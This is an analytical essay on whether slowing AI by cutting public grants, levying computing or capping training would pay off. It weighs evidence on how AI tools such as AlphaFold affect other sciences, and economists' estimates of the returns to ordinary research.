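Clancy left AI out of his model partly because company laboratories drive AI research. In the life sciences, he wrote in 2024, universities still make most of the fundamental advances. So a public funder who wanted to slow a dangerous field could do far more by cutting certain kinds of biology than by cutting AI. Nothing about company spending since 2024 weakens this point.

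### The cuts of the 1970s

The closest historical case began in Britain in 1971, when the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. He submitted his report in 1972 and the council published it in 1973. Lighthill supported practical work on automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed work that tried to join the two into a general science of machine intelligence.

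Lighthill spent 39 days on the review, which was not a neutral test of the field. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, also finds that the council steered the report at the start.

It is hard to establish how much money Edinburgh lost or how many people left as a result. Two senior scientists, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, did leave, but Lighthill later blamed their departures on difficulties at Edinburgh. Gregory already had a Bristol address on the 1971 list of people to consult, so the cuts cannot explain his move.

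The best sign of how long the damage lasted is a second official review, from October 1982, in which Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had endorsed Lighthill's conclusions in 1973, which makes his later advice stronger evidence. British AI may have been short of money for about nine years, at least at its main centre. The recommendation also implies that Edinburgh still had a group worth strengthening, though nobody can say how much more it would have achieved with steady funding.

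In 1973, the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA, from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, most of it at MIT and Stanford. The NSF, another public funder, took over more of the responsibility for basic research and so replaced at least some of the money.

The field seems to have grown in the years that followed, which many histories call the first "AI winter". According to the Communications of the ACM column, SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by the middle of 1978, while the society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. But membership measures interest in AI, and a student who joined SIGART could not do the work of a well-equipped laboratory at MIT. The leading laboratories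 may have slowed down while the wider field expanded.

Cuts did more lasting damage where a field had few other customers. American funding for machine translation largely stopped after a critical government report in 1966. According to a Communications of the ACM column on the following decade, the real AI winter began when a government-funded bubble in expert systems (programs that reason from specialists' rules) collapsed, and the slump lasted two decades. Lost funding does not explain the whole slump, because people had also lost faith in the technology.

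According to the first of the two columns, early AI was so vulnerable to government decisions because a handful of laboratories did most of the work, needed expensive computers and had little to sell. A few laboratories still dominate and their computers cost far more, but they now have plenty to sell. If the field kept growing through the 1970s with almost no commercial income, a cut in public grants would be much less likely to stop it now.

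### From less money to slower progress

A cut in research money slows AI progress by a smaller percentage than the cut itself. The *elasticity* of AI progress to research input is the percentage by which progress speeds up when the input rises by 1%. If the elasticity is ε, multiplying the input by k multiplies the pace of progress by k^ε. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the input reduces the pace to 0.5^0.5, or about 71%, of what it was.

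The elasticity may be below one partly because teams working in parallel duplicate each other's work, so a cut removes some work that another team would have done anyway. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this duplication "stepping on toes".

Gan assumes that a company's research capacity grows with the square root of the computing power it uses for capability research, an elasticity of one half. In Gan's example, a company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Its total computing doubles every six months, so its research capacity doubles every 12 months. If its computing were not growing, halving the share that goes to research would make the company take 1.41 times as long, a delay of 7.5 months. With growth, the delay is shorter because the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

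Accumulated research after t months can be measured as 2^(t/12) − 1 units. At full speed, the company accumulates 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83 units, by month 18, when it finishes. At 71% of that pace, it needs as long as a full-speed company would take to accumulate 1.83 × 1.41, or 2.59 units. That is 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months.

Gan assumes the elasticity and does not estimate it. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a model to AI results spanning one to five decades, including an index of the best performance on standard tests. It finds that research output rises with computing to the power 0.2 and with labour to the power 0.8. Halving computing alone would reduce output to 87% of its original level, halving only the number of researchers would reduce it to 57%, and halving both would reduce it to 50%. On these figures, cutting researchers slows AI much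 more than cutting computing by the same proportion. Computing has still driven most of the historical progress because it grew much faster than the number of researchers.

The 0.2 may be too low for today's systems. Most of those five decades came before the very large models, and the share of the world's computing that went to AI research is uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well researchers' work can substitute for computing at leading AI companies, and its two models give opposite results. In the baseline model, a company can largely make up for a shortage of chips with more work by researchers. In the other model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, extra researchers are almost no help without extra chips.

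Even with this uncertainty, cutting public grants would clearly do little to slow AI. With an f of 0.8 and an elasticity of one half, ending the NSF grants that fund 1% to 3% of AI research would slow progress by roughly 0.4% to 1.2%, so a year's progress would take about 1.5 to 4.5 days longer. If none of the money were replaced and the elasticity were one, the delay would still be less than two weeks. These estimates assume that a university dollar contributes as much to progress as a company dollar. Even if it contributed five times as much, the slowdown would be modest.

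### Levies on computing and on model use

A government that wants a larger slowdown has to affect company spending. It could tax computing by charging for chips, for the number of calculations, or for the electricity that data centres use. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data-centre electricity.

If a levy adds 25% to the price of computing and a company keeps its total spending fixed, the company can buy 80% as much computing. With an elasticity of one half, its research continues at about 89% of the old pace. A levy that doubled the price would reduce the pace to about 71%.

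A small levy would raise a lot of money without slowing AI much. If companies kept their total AI spending, including the levy, to the $300 billion they were set to spend in 2025, a 3% levy on all of their AI spending would raise about $8.7 billion, almost exactly the NSF's entire budget. AI research would slow by about 1.5%. If the main aim is to fund other sciences, this looks much better than cutting the NSF's AI grants, which would free less than $1 billion.

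Companies might not respond this way, however. They could raise more from investors and buy the same number of chips, or protect research by leaving less computing for customers. In a 2026 filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" for research, customers and internal use, so it could choose which of these to cut if the whole pool were taxed. Any response would probably take time, because Anthropic says it buys most of its computing under multi-year commitments.

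A levy on electricity could push computing to places with lower taxes, and it would also fall on data-centre work unrelated to AI. Faivre and Cen think such a tax might not reduce the number of data centres but could encourage companies to train models more efficiently. More efficient training would help the electricity grid but undo part of the slowdown. They suggest using the revenue for grid upgrades, lower bills for nearby residents, and the auditors and technical staff who oversee AI. A legislature could also spend it on safety research or unrelated sciences.

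Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on model use, charged on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that companies bill for. With a 10% tax, a company would owe 10 cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. The tax would apply to sales to final customers but not to services sold from one business to another. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count and report it to the government, using an average rate if it could not verify the count.

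Irwin and colleagues designed the token tax to pay for the effects of automation while sparing AI development, so it suits someone who wants revenue rather than a slowdown. They rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on calculations, though these ratings are judgments, not measurements. A token tax would still slow research a little if it left companies with less income to reinvest.

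A company can't avoid a tax on token sales by moving its data centre abroad, because the government collects the tax where customers use the model. The tax would also raise revenue for countries that use AI but have few chips. Its main gap is that customers can avoid it by running an openly available model on their own machines, since nobody is selling them tokens. The tax also misses a company's own research, because an AI system that runs experiments inside the company has no paying customer.

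### Tax credits, disagreement about risk, and caps

Many governments subsidise company research through the tax system, and could exclude AI from the subsidy. A research tax credit lets a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. If the credit is worth 10 cents on the dollar, removing it raises the company's cost for each dollar of research from 90 cents to a dollar. A company that kept its own spending fixed would then do 10% less research. If the elasticity were one half, meaning that research falls by about 0.5% for each 1% rise in its cost, the company would do about 5% less.

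If a government ended its tax credit for AI research, companies could avoid part of the loss by describing AI work as ordinary software or drug research, or by moving staff to a country that still offers a credit. A developer without taxable profits might lose little at first, because it has little use for a credit until it owes tax. The government could spend the revenue it recovers on a more generous credit for other fields.

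Taxes also work poorly when companies and governments disagree about the danger. Economists often recommend a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges a company for the harm it does to others so that the company takes that harm into account. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows why this can fail for AI. In its model, a developer decides whether to release a system to everyone at once or test it on a limited group first. Developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each one is.

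If the government charges for harm after it happens, a developer who thinks harm is very unlikely expects to pay almost nothing and releases too early. The government could raise the rate to offset this optimism, but it would need to know how optimistic the developer is. If it guesses wrong, a cautious developer may hold back a useful system, and a reckless developer may still release a dangerous one.

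Guerreiro and colleagues recommend an approval rule instead. The regulator either allows release or requires a limited trial, after which it decides whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. In their model, this rule gives the best outcome without anyone needing to know what the developer believes. But it relies on the regulator's own view of the risk, so any error in that view will carry over into the regulator's decisions.

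That result is about releasing products, and it applies less directly to a levy on computing, which a developer pays whether or not it expects a disaster. But the government still cannot predict how much research the levy will prevent, because that depends on how valuable each developer expects its next model to be.

A cap avoids this problem by fixing the quantity. A government might limit the computing used in a single training run, or the share of a company's computing that goes to capability research. If a cap halves the computing available for research, the pace falls to 71% of its previous level under Gan's assumption, whatever the company believes about risk. In Gan's baseline, each percentage point of computing moved from capability to safety research delays the final stage by about three days.

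Companies can get around caps by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones, finding methods that need less computing, or describing capability research as safety research. Gan cites work showing that chip monitoring can verify rules on large training runs and that cloud providers can distinguish training from ordinary use, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Gan also rules out any policy that delays a stage of progress by more than 12 months, because the AI Futures Project judges that a foreign rival needs about a year to catch up.

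A cap raises no money for other fields, such as astronomy, unless the government auctions permits to use computing. It does free chips inside the company, which can use them to serve customers or, if the rule requires it, for safety research.

### When AI systems do the research

These estimates change as AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, because these systems run on chips and cutting computing would also cut labour. With the fitted exponents of 0.2 for computing and 0.8 for labour, halving a company's computing leaves output at 87% if people do all the labour. If AI systems did all of it, and their number was proportional to the chips available, halving the computing would halve both inputs and leave output at 50%. Levies and caps on computing would then slow AI much more than they do now, and removing human researchers would slow it less.

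This extreme case is unlikely to arrive all at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do, and assumes that extra work on one task cannot fully make up for too little on another. Better AI gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the set of tasks that need people. As long as some tasks need people, a shortage of them can still slow the rest of the research. Ending the grants that train young researchers could therefore reduce AI research by more than the grants' small share of spending would suggest.

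Growth in computing can offset a one-time cut. Anthropic's spending on computing doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of that spending. Gan takes both figures from the company itself, and other companies may differ. If the amount of computing grows as fast as the spending, a levy that reduces it by a fifth sets the company back by about two months. The government would have to keep raising the levy to slow the company further. A tax on tokens would also miss much of the computing, because paying customers account for a minority of the spending.

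In Gan's model, halving the research share multiplies the time to every stage by 1.41 when computing is constant, because it slows each stage in the same proportion. This holds even though AI improves AI research, which goes ten times as fast at the final stage as at the start for the same computing. The gap in ability on a given date does grow, because the full-speed company is already using stronger systems.

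Better data would make these estimates much more precise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that existing estimates of how well labour and computing substitute for each other are inconclusive, and that there are still no figures for how companies' research spending has changed over time. It suggests that AI companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing, using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

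## What AI research adds to other sciences, and where it narrows them

Part of the value of a dollar spent on AI research comes from what it does for biology, chemistry and other fields. This part, s, is included in the term a in the equation, so cutting AI research loses it.

An AI tool can rank candidates, so that a chemist with ten thousand possible molecules tests only the most promising fifty. It can predict something that is expensive to measure, such as the shape of a protein. It can also automate analysis, such as counting cells in microscope images. How much these tools help depends on what else limits the research. A ranking is little use to a chemist who can't afford to test even fifty molecules, and automated analysis does little for a field that is short of data.

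### A model of AI as guided search

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) model the ranking of candidate designs. If a scientist has N ingredients and can include or leave out each one, there are 2^N possible designs. Three ingredients give eight designs, and thirty give over a billion.

1. A predictive model gives each design a probability of success, q. The model can be a theory, a scientist's intuition or an AI system.
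2. The scientist ranks the designs from the highest q to the lowest.
3. A success is worth 1 and each test costs c. She works down the list as long as q is at least c, because a test with a lower chance costs more than it returns on average.
4. She stops at the first success, or when no remaining design is worth testing.

Let h(z) be the chance that the design in place z works, given that every earlier one failed, and let Z be the number of designs worth testing. Her chance of success is

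P = 1 − (1 − h(1))(1 − h(2))…(1 − h(Z))

If E is the number of tests she expects to run, her expected profit is P − cE.

For example, suppose a scientist has eight designs and each test costs 0.1. Without a useful theory, each design has a 12.5% chance of success. She is willing to test all eight, and she succeeds 66% of the time, with an average of 5.3 tests and a profit of 0.13. Suppose an AI system then gives one design a 60% chance, another 20%, a third 12% and the other five 1.6% each. The average chance is still 12.5%, but she knows which designs to test first. She tests at most three and succeeds 72% of the time, with an average of 1.7 tests and a profit of 0.55.

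The AI system adds 0.42 in this example. If each test cost 0.5, it would add only 0.1, because she could afford to test only the top design. It would also add only about 0.1 if each test cost 0.01, because she could cheaply test every design. AI ranking is therefore worth most in fields where tests are expensive but affordable.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI may not arrive without heavy investment in testing. The speed of tests matters as well as their cost, because a laboratory whose tests take months may run many at once and pay for some that an early success would have made unnecessary. Moving money from AI research into faster laboratories could therefore raise the value of existing AI.

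The same three economists extend the idea in a 2026 chapter called *AI in Science*, which shares its title with the survey by Codreanu and colleagues. They model scientific productivity by multiplying together the productivity of four tasks: choosing questions, having ideas, designing solutions and testing them. If AI doubles productivity in design but the extra designs overwhelm the testers and halve productivity in testing, total productivity does not change.

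In a calculation by the economist Charles Jones, automating all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, raises output by only 50%. By the same arithmetic, if analysis takes a third of the time on each laboratory project and AI makes it instant, the laboratory can finish at most 50% more projects, because each still takes two-thirds as long as before.

### What AlphaFold did for biology

The best measurement of an AI tool's effect on another science concerns AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence. The structure helps biologists work out what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it. Finding one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, DeepMind put about 365,000 predicted structures online for free, and a year later it had covered more than 200 million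 proteins.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) used this release as a natural experiment. The predictions added little for proteins that already had experimental structures, but they were new information for the rest. Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups changed after the release, a method called difference-in-differences.

Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins in SwissProt, a database whose curators link each protein to the papers that add real knowledge about it. Only about 8% of SwissProt proteins had an experimental structure. Hill and Stein excluded papers that merely reported a structure and counted the rest from 2017 to 2024. Proteins with known structures started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each as those without, so the study compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers. Before the release, paper counts for the two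 groups had grown at similar rates.

After AlphaFold's release, research on proteins without a known structure rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on proteins with one. By 2024 the difference had reached 35% to 40%. One example is Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. AlphaFold's prediction led a team studying zebrafish to suspect that Tmem81 helps sperm bind to eggs, and the team's later experiments supported the idea.

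These percentages are relative, which matters a great deal for s. If biologists only switched from well-known proteins to neglected ones, total research didn't grow. If research on the well-known proteins continued as before, the total grew, but by less than these percentages. By Hill and Stein's averages, proteins without a structure had attracted roughly 39% to 56% of the papers, so a rise of 16% to 25% in that part would increase all the protein research they counted by about 6% to 14%. The true gain is probably between zero and 14%, though a switch toward neglected proteins may be valuable in itself.

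The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If AlphaFold caused the whole 35% difference in 2024, about a quarter of that year's papers on the neglected proteins would not have been written without it. But only about 2% of all protein papers cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. The rate was about 50% higher for the neglected proteins, which is consistent with AlphaFold causing the difference but is still far below a quarter. Hill and Stein suggest that many researchers use the predictions without citing them. Papers that used AlphaFold may also have prompted others that didn't.

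Their other tests also found a positive effect. When they also counted a protein as known if biologists had solved a fairly similar one, the effect shrank to between 7% and 17%. Another test compared short proteins with and without predictions, because DeepMind made none for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Research grew far more on the short proteins with predictions, but the estimate for 2024 ranges from 2 times to 200 times, so the test supports a positive effect but gives almost no indication of its size.

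### Why experiments continued and drug research has not shifted

Structural biologists kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. More than 60% of the structures they submitted near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so they weren't just finishing old projects.

One possible reason is that predictions can't fully replace experiments. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while an experiment can show the shape it takes when a drug is attached.

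Another possible reason is that experts prefer the work they have spent years learning, even when it has become less useful. Hill and Stein doubt this because leading journals still publish the results. But other structural biologists probably review many of those papers, so publication is not independent evidence that the work is still useful.

AlphaFold made some experiments easier. Most researchers who use x-rays interpret their data by starting from the structure of a similar protein. Where no similar structure existed, just under half managed to use this method before AlphaFold's release, and about 70% did afterwards. But the number of new structures hardly changed, perhaps because researchers still have to grow protein crystals and collect the x-ray data.

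The cost of determining AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures by experiment is a poor measure of its value. At $100,000 each, the experiments would have cost $20 trillion, but nobody would have paid for them, and laboratories did not cancel the experiments they had planned.

AlphaFold has had no measurable effect on drug development so far. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether possible drug molecules bind to a protein, and found no significant shift toward proteins whose structure AlphaFold had revealed. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the estimate is imprecise, only 1% of the proteins had any such tests, and drug companies keep many results private.

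A protein's structure probably isn't enough to prompt drug research. Before a company invests in a protein, someone has to show that it plays a part in a disease. It is less likely that biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter most for medicine. An estimate that Hill and Stein cite puts the number of proteins that drugs could target at up to 4,500, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those. Disease research on the neglected proteins has increased, so drug research may follow. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years, and most of AlphaFold's medical value, if it comes, is still ahead.

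Findings also differ on who gains. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) finds that AlphaFold helped researchers at lower-ranked universities publish in top journals. But Hill and Stein cite a study that found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and that the citation gap between them and their colleagues widened.

### Evidence from the rest of science

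AlphaFold may be close to the best case for AI in science, because its task was unusually well defined and biologists had spent fifty years building up the protein structures it learned from. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) concludes that robust evidence of AI's effects on science as a whole is limited.

The limited evidence shows that researchers produce more papers with AI, but not clearly better ones. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, review a study of 2.1 million preprints in which researchers who used language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. The largest gains were in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers. But Castellacci and colleagues see no matching rise in novelty. The preprint study also found that complex writing, which used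 to be a sign of a better paper, had become a sign of a weaker one.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) report a more favourable result in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, which compares AI and non-AI papers in a sample of over a million. They count a paper as creative if it is both novel and highly cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth on this measure.

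Citation counts may make AI research look better than it is, however. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) examined 227 million works and concluded that AI papers receive more citations than they merit. In most fields, journals also retract AI papers more often than other papers. If researchers cite AI papers partly because AI is fashionable, Ding and colleagues' measure will overstate how creative those papers are.

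Language models also create extra work for scientists. An audit that Castellacci and colleagues cite found one made-up reference for every 277 medical papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. Readers and reviewers have to spend time catching these, and surveys of time saved will miss that work if they cover only authors.

For now, the estimate of s should exclude mathematics written by AI systems. An unchecked proof may contain an error that makes it worthless, so the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how much mathematics anyone has learned. Software that checks proofs line by line can catch logical errors, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and that the result is worth having.

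### Whether AI narrows science

The main evidence that AI narrows science comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues' 2026 *Nature* paper, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*. They used a language model to identify papers that used AI from the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, dated 1980 to 2025, and found 310,957 (0.75%).

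Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. If AI had caused all of these differences, its effect would be very large.

Much of the difference in output between AI users and other scientists is probably due to selection. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published at least one AI paper, so those who publish more have more chances to qualify. Suppose every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, regardless of author. A scientist with two papers would have a 1.5% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with fifty papers would have a 31% chance. AI users would then look far more productive even if AI had not increased their output. The comparison of yearly output has the same problem if it used the same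 rule.

Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers, and the AI users still did better. This comparison reduces selection bias, but scientists who start out alike can still differ in ambition, funding or luck, and the more successful ones may find it easier to take up AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Other evidence suggests that a threefold gain is far too large. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, which would let someone with a 45-hour week do about 18% more. That survey and the preprint study both cover newer tools than those used in most of the papers Hao and colleagues studied, and neither indicates a gain close to threefold.

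The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found is smaller. They turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. After 1,000 repetitions, the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Press summaries describe this as a 4.63% fall in the volume of topics that scientists study, but Hao and colleagues did not count topics.

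AI papers cover somewhat less ground than an equal number of other papers. This doesn't mean science as a whole has narrowed, since the other 99% of papers are still there. Part of the difference could come from vocabulary, because two papers that both describe a neural network may be measured as more similar than their subjects are. Still, Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 70% of over 200 subfields, and AI papers also clustered more tightly on a few problems, so some real concentration seems likely.

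Hao and colleagues measured engagement by taking all the papers that cite a given paper and counting how often they also cite one another. Ten papers that cite the same work form 45 pairs. If nine of those pairs have a citation between them, engagement is 20%, and the reported 22% fall would reduce the nine to about seven. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI draws many scientists to popular topics without creating connected new fields. A more favourable explanation is that AI papers are useful to people in very different subjects, who have no reason to cite each other. The study's data give this some support, because papers that cite an AI paper span a slightly wider range of subjects than those that cite other papers.

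AI could also narrow science by changing who works in it. Teams behind AI papers had 31% fewer junior scientists. If AI is doing work that used to train students, some of today's gain will be offset by losses in later research.

### Why AlphaFold had the opposite effect

AlphaFold moved researchers' attention toward neglected proteins, but Hao and colleagues found that AI papers concentrate in familiar areas. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, by Sun, Choi and Yin, also uses AlphaFold to challenge the worry that AI narrows science.

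Both findings can be right. Hao and colleagues found that the supply of data strongly influenced where scientists use AI, while funding priorities made almost no difference. Training a model requires data, so scientists pick subjects that have plenty. AlphaFold gave biologists new information about proteins for which they had little. AI probably narrows a field when researchers use it to analyse the data they already have, and widens it when it supplies information they lack.

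Hao and colleagues looked for mentions of AI in titles and abstracts, and they acknowledge that this misses uses not mentioned there. A biologist who gets an idea from AlphaFold and then spends two years on experiments may write an abstract entirely about the protein. The study could therefore miss many cases in which AI widened research.

A funder who worries about narrowing could therefore pay for new data in neglected subjects, as a University of Chicago summary of Hao and colleagues' work recommends. The money can come from an AI budget or another field's, and either way the new data makes existing AI more useful.

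It is unclear whether better AI would stop the narrowing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans, who treats AI as a tool that fills the gaps between things people already know. In his models, moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in familiar areas, so scientists do more incremental research. They take on more novel work only when AI is capable enough. If the models are right, a funding cut that kept AI at a moderate level would prolong the period in which it narrows science.

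Bazzichi and colleagues' own model can give the opposite result. In it, companies invent by combining either similar ideas or distant ones, and each invention gives them a temporary monopoly. At first, AI makes distant ideas easier to combine, so companies become more adventurous. But AI also helps rivals replace each invention sooner. Past some level of automation, a bold invention no longer earns money for long enough to justify the risk, and companies go back to small improvements.

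Gans's models fit university scientists better, and the model with monopolies fits companies better. All these models are theoretical, so a funder can't use them to determine how close today's AI is to the point where its effect reverses. But they show that the narrowing in past data may not continue as AI improves. Most of those data come from much weaker systems than today's.

### Scientific tools and general-purpose models

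Most of the good evidence of benefits concerns specialised tools. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures and does little else. The methods that Hao and colleagues found most often include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which recognise images well. A laboratory can run many of these on its own computers. People who want to slow AI down are concerned with large general-purpose models instead.

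If a government cut only the research that makes general-purpose models more capable, scientists would lose the next models' improvements in writing, programming, searching the literature and suggesting hypotheses.

That loss would affect some fields more than others. Researchers with a large database can train a specialised tool such as AlphaFold, but a historian or a field ecologist may have no such database, and a general-purpose model may be the only AI that helps her. AlphaFold has done nothing for the social sciences and humanities, the fields with the largest reported gains from language models.

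General-purpose models may do more than specialised tools to make scientists think alike. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study which found that leading models from four companies made very similar mistakes in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8. If laboratories around the world ask these models what to study next, they may get much the same bad advice. Specialised tools also make mistakes, but an error in predicting protein shapes, for example, doesn't affect geology.

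Specialised tools are also hard to separate cleanly from frontier research, meaning research on the most capable general-purpose systems, because they borrow from it. AlphaFold uses attention, a method for working out which parts of the input bear on each other. Attention became widespread after Google researchers built a translation system around it in 2017. DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, also had the staff and computers of a company that develops general-purpose AI. A university might have built something similar eventually, but groups had been competing to predict protein structures since 1994, and their progress was slow until DeepMind entered in 2018.

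Frontier AI research also leads to cheap models later. Castro-Torres and colleagues sorted their 227 million works with a small language model that anyone can download. This took 96 processors about 92 hours, or roughly 8,800 processor-hours, which would cost less than $18,000 at an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour. Few academic groups could afford to pay people to read 227 million abstracts. The model is small and fairly harmless, but it probably wouldn't exist if companies had not spent years learning to build larger ones.

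A cut to frontier research would therefore also slow the development of specialised tools, but only after a few years, because scientists could at first go on adapting existing methods. Ding and colleagues found that papers adapting AI to a scientific problem introduce more new concepts than papers using it off the shelf. Adapting AI in this way requires people who understand both AI and the science, and university grants often pay to train them. A funder that wants to slow general-purpose AI while losing as little knowledge as possible should keep paying for this training.

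### How large the gain might be

Suppose one year of AI research costs A and raises the output of all other research by a fraction g. The gain lasts T years, until someone would have made the same advance anyway. If other research costs R a year, then

s = gRT / A

This measures s in dollars of ordinary research. When s is 1, a dollar of AI research helps other fields as much as a dollar spent on them directly.

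Total American research spending is about $1 trillion a year, and the earlier guess for company AI research was $30 billion to $100 billion. If the gain lasts five years, s reaches 1 when a year of AI research raises the output of other American research by 0.6% to 2%. Counting benefits abroad would lower that threshold.

A gain of that size is plausible, but nobody has shown it. If the scientists in the surveys are right, existing AI has raised their output by more than 10%, or about 2% a year if that took five years of research. But those gains are self-reported, and more output often means more papers instead of more knowledge. A value for s between about 0.3 and 2 seems reasonable for the average dollar, though this is a judgement. The next dollar probably adds less, because companies have already funded their most promising projects.

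Specialised tools can do far better. A $100 million project that raises output by 5% for five years in a field that spends $10 billion a year would add the equivalent of $2.5 billion of research, so s would be 25. But AlphaFold is famous because it worked, so it doesn't show how such projects do on average. If only one in twenty succeeds and the rest achieve nothing, s averages 1.25. A funder who can pick projects even slightly better than that has a good reason to keep paying for scientific AI.

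This makes cutting public AI budgets look worse, because the medical AI projects the NIH funds are much more like AlphaFold than like a general-purpose model. A levy on computing would fall mainly on large models and spare most specialised tools, which need far fewer chips.

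## What the same money yields in other fields

If we measure AI's help to other sciences in dollars of ordinary research, we still need to know what a dollar of ordinary research is worth. This value is b in the equation, and economists usually estimate it at several dollars.

Some economists estimate the return on research by studying a single technology. In 1958 Zvi Griliches compared the cost of developing hybrid corn with the value of the extra corn that farmers grew, and found a return of about $7 per dollar. But economists rarely write case studies of research that failed. Others test whether firms become more productive when related firms do more research. This method includes failed research but misses most basic research, whose benefits can take decades to appear and may do so in an unrelated industry. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022)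 avoids both problems by treating the whole economy as one case.

### A return calculated from economic growth

If the United States stopped all research for a year and then resumed the same projects, it would save a year's research spending, about 2.7% of national income. It would also reach every later level of income a year late. Income per person grows by about 1.8% a year, so Americans would be about 1.8% poorer in every later year.

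To compare a permanent loss with a one-off saving, Jones and Summers use a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year people wait for it. At 5%, losing 1.8% of income forever is like losing 1.8 / 0.05, or 36%, of one year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a return of $13.3 per dollar. In symbols,

return per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the growth rate, r the discount rate, x research spending and y national income. The choice of r matters a great deal. At 7% the return is $9.5, and at 2% it is $33.3.

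The $13.3 is probably too high, because it is calculated as if research paid off at once and caused all growth. The return falls to $8.1 if the benefits take 10 years to arrive, and to $4.9 if they take 20. Many ideas also require investment in new equipment. A better microprocessor design, for example, is useless until someone builds the chip. Counting this investment as a cost lowers the return to between $4.0 and $5.3. If half of all growth would happen without any research or investment, the $4.0 becomes $2.0.

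Other corrections raise the return. Official statistics understate growth when products improve, and they leave out most of the value of living longer. American growth also comes partly from foreign research, whose cost the calculation omits, but the same calculation for the G7 countries together gives $17.6. Jones and Summers consider $5 conservative and think $10 or even $20 is plausible. The lower figures seem safer for a budget decision, because the upward corrections depend on hard questions such as how to price an extra year of life.

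### A return calculated from budget changes

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied research funding at NASA, the NIH, the NSF and the defence and energy departments since the Second World War. They picked out the large budget changes that had little to do with the state of the economy, and followed business productivity for 15 years after each one.

Productivity responds slowly to increases in civilian research funding, with the clearest gains after 8 to 15 years. State and local governments tend to build more schools and roads after these increases, so Fieldhouse and Mertens subtract the effect of that building. They find that a 1% larger stock of government research raises output by about 0.11%. The stock is worth about 6% of national income, so enlarging it by 1% costs about 0.06% of income. Dividing 0.11 by 0.06 gives about $1.80 of extra output a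 year for each dollar added to the stock.

Their preferred estimate is slightly lower, at $1.71 a year per dollar (171%), and their reliable estimates run from about 140% to 210%. The total return on a grant also depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. If it loses 16% of its value a year and the discount rate is 7%, the total is 1.71 / (0.16 + 0.07), or $7.43 per dollar.

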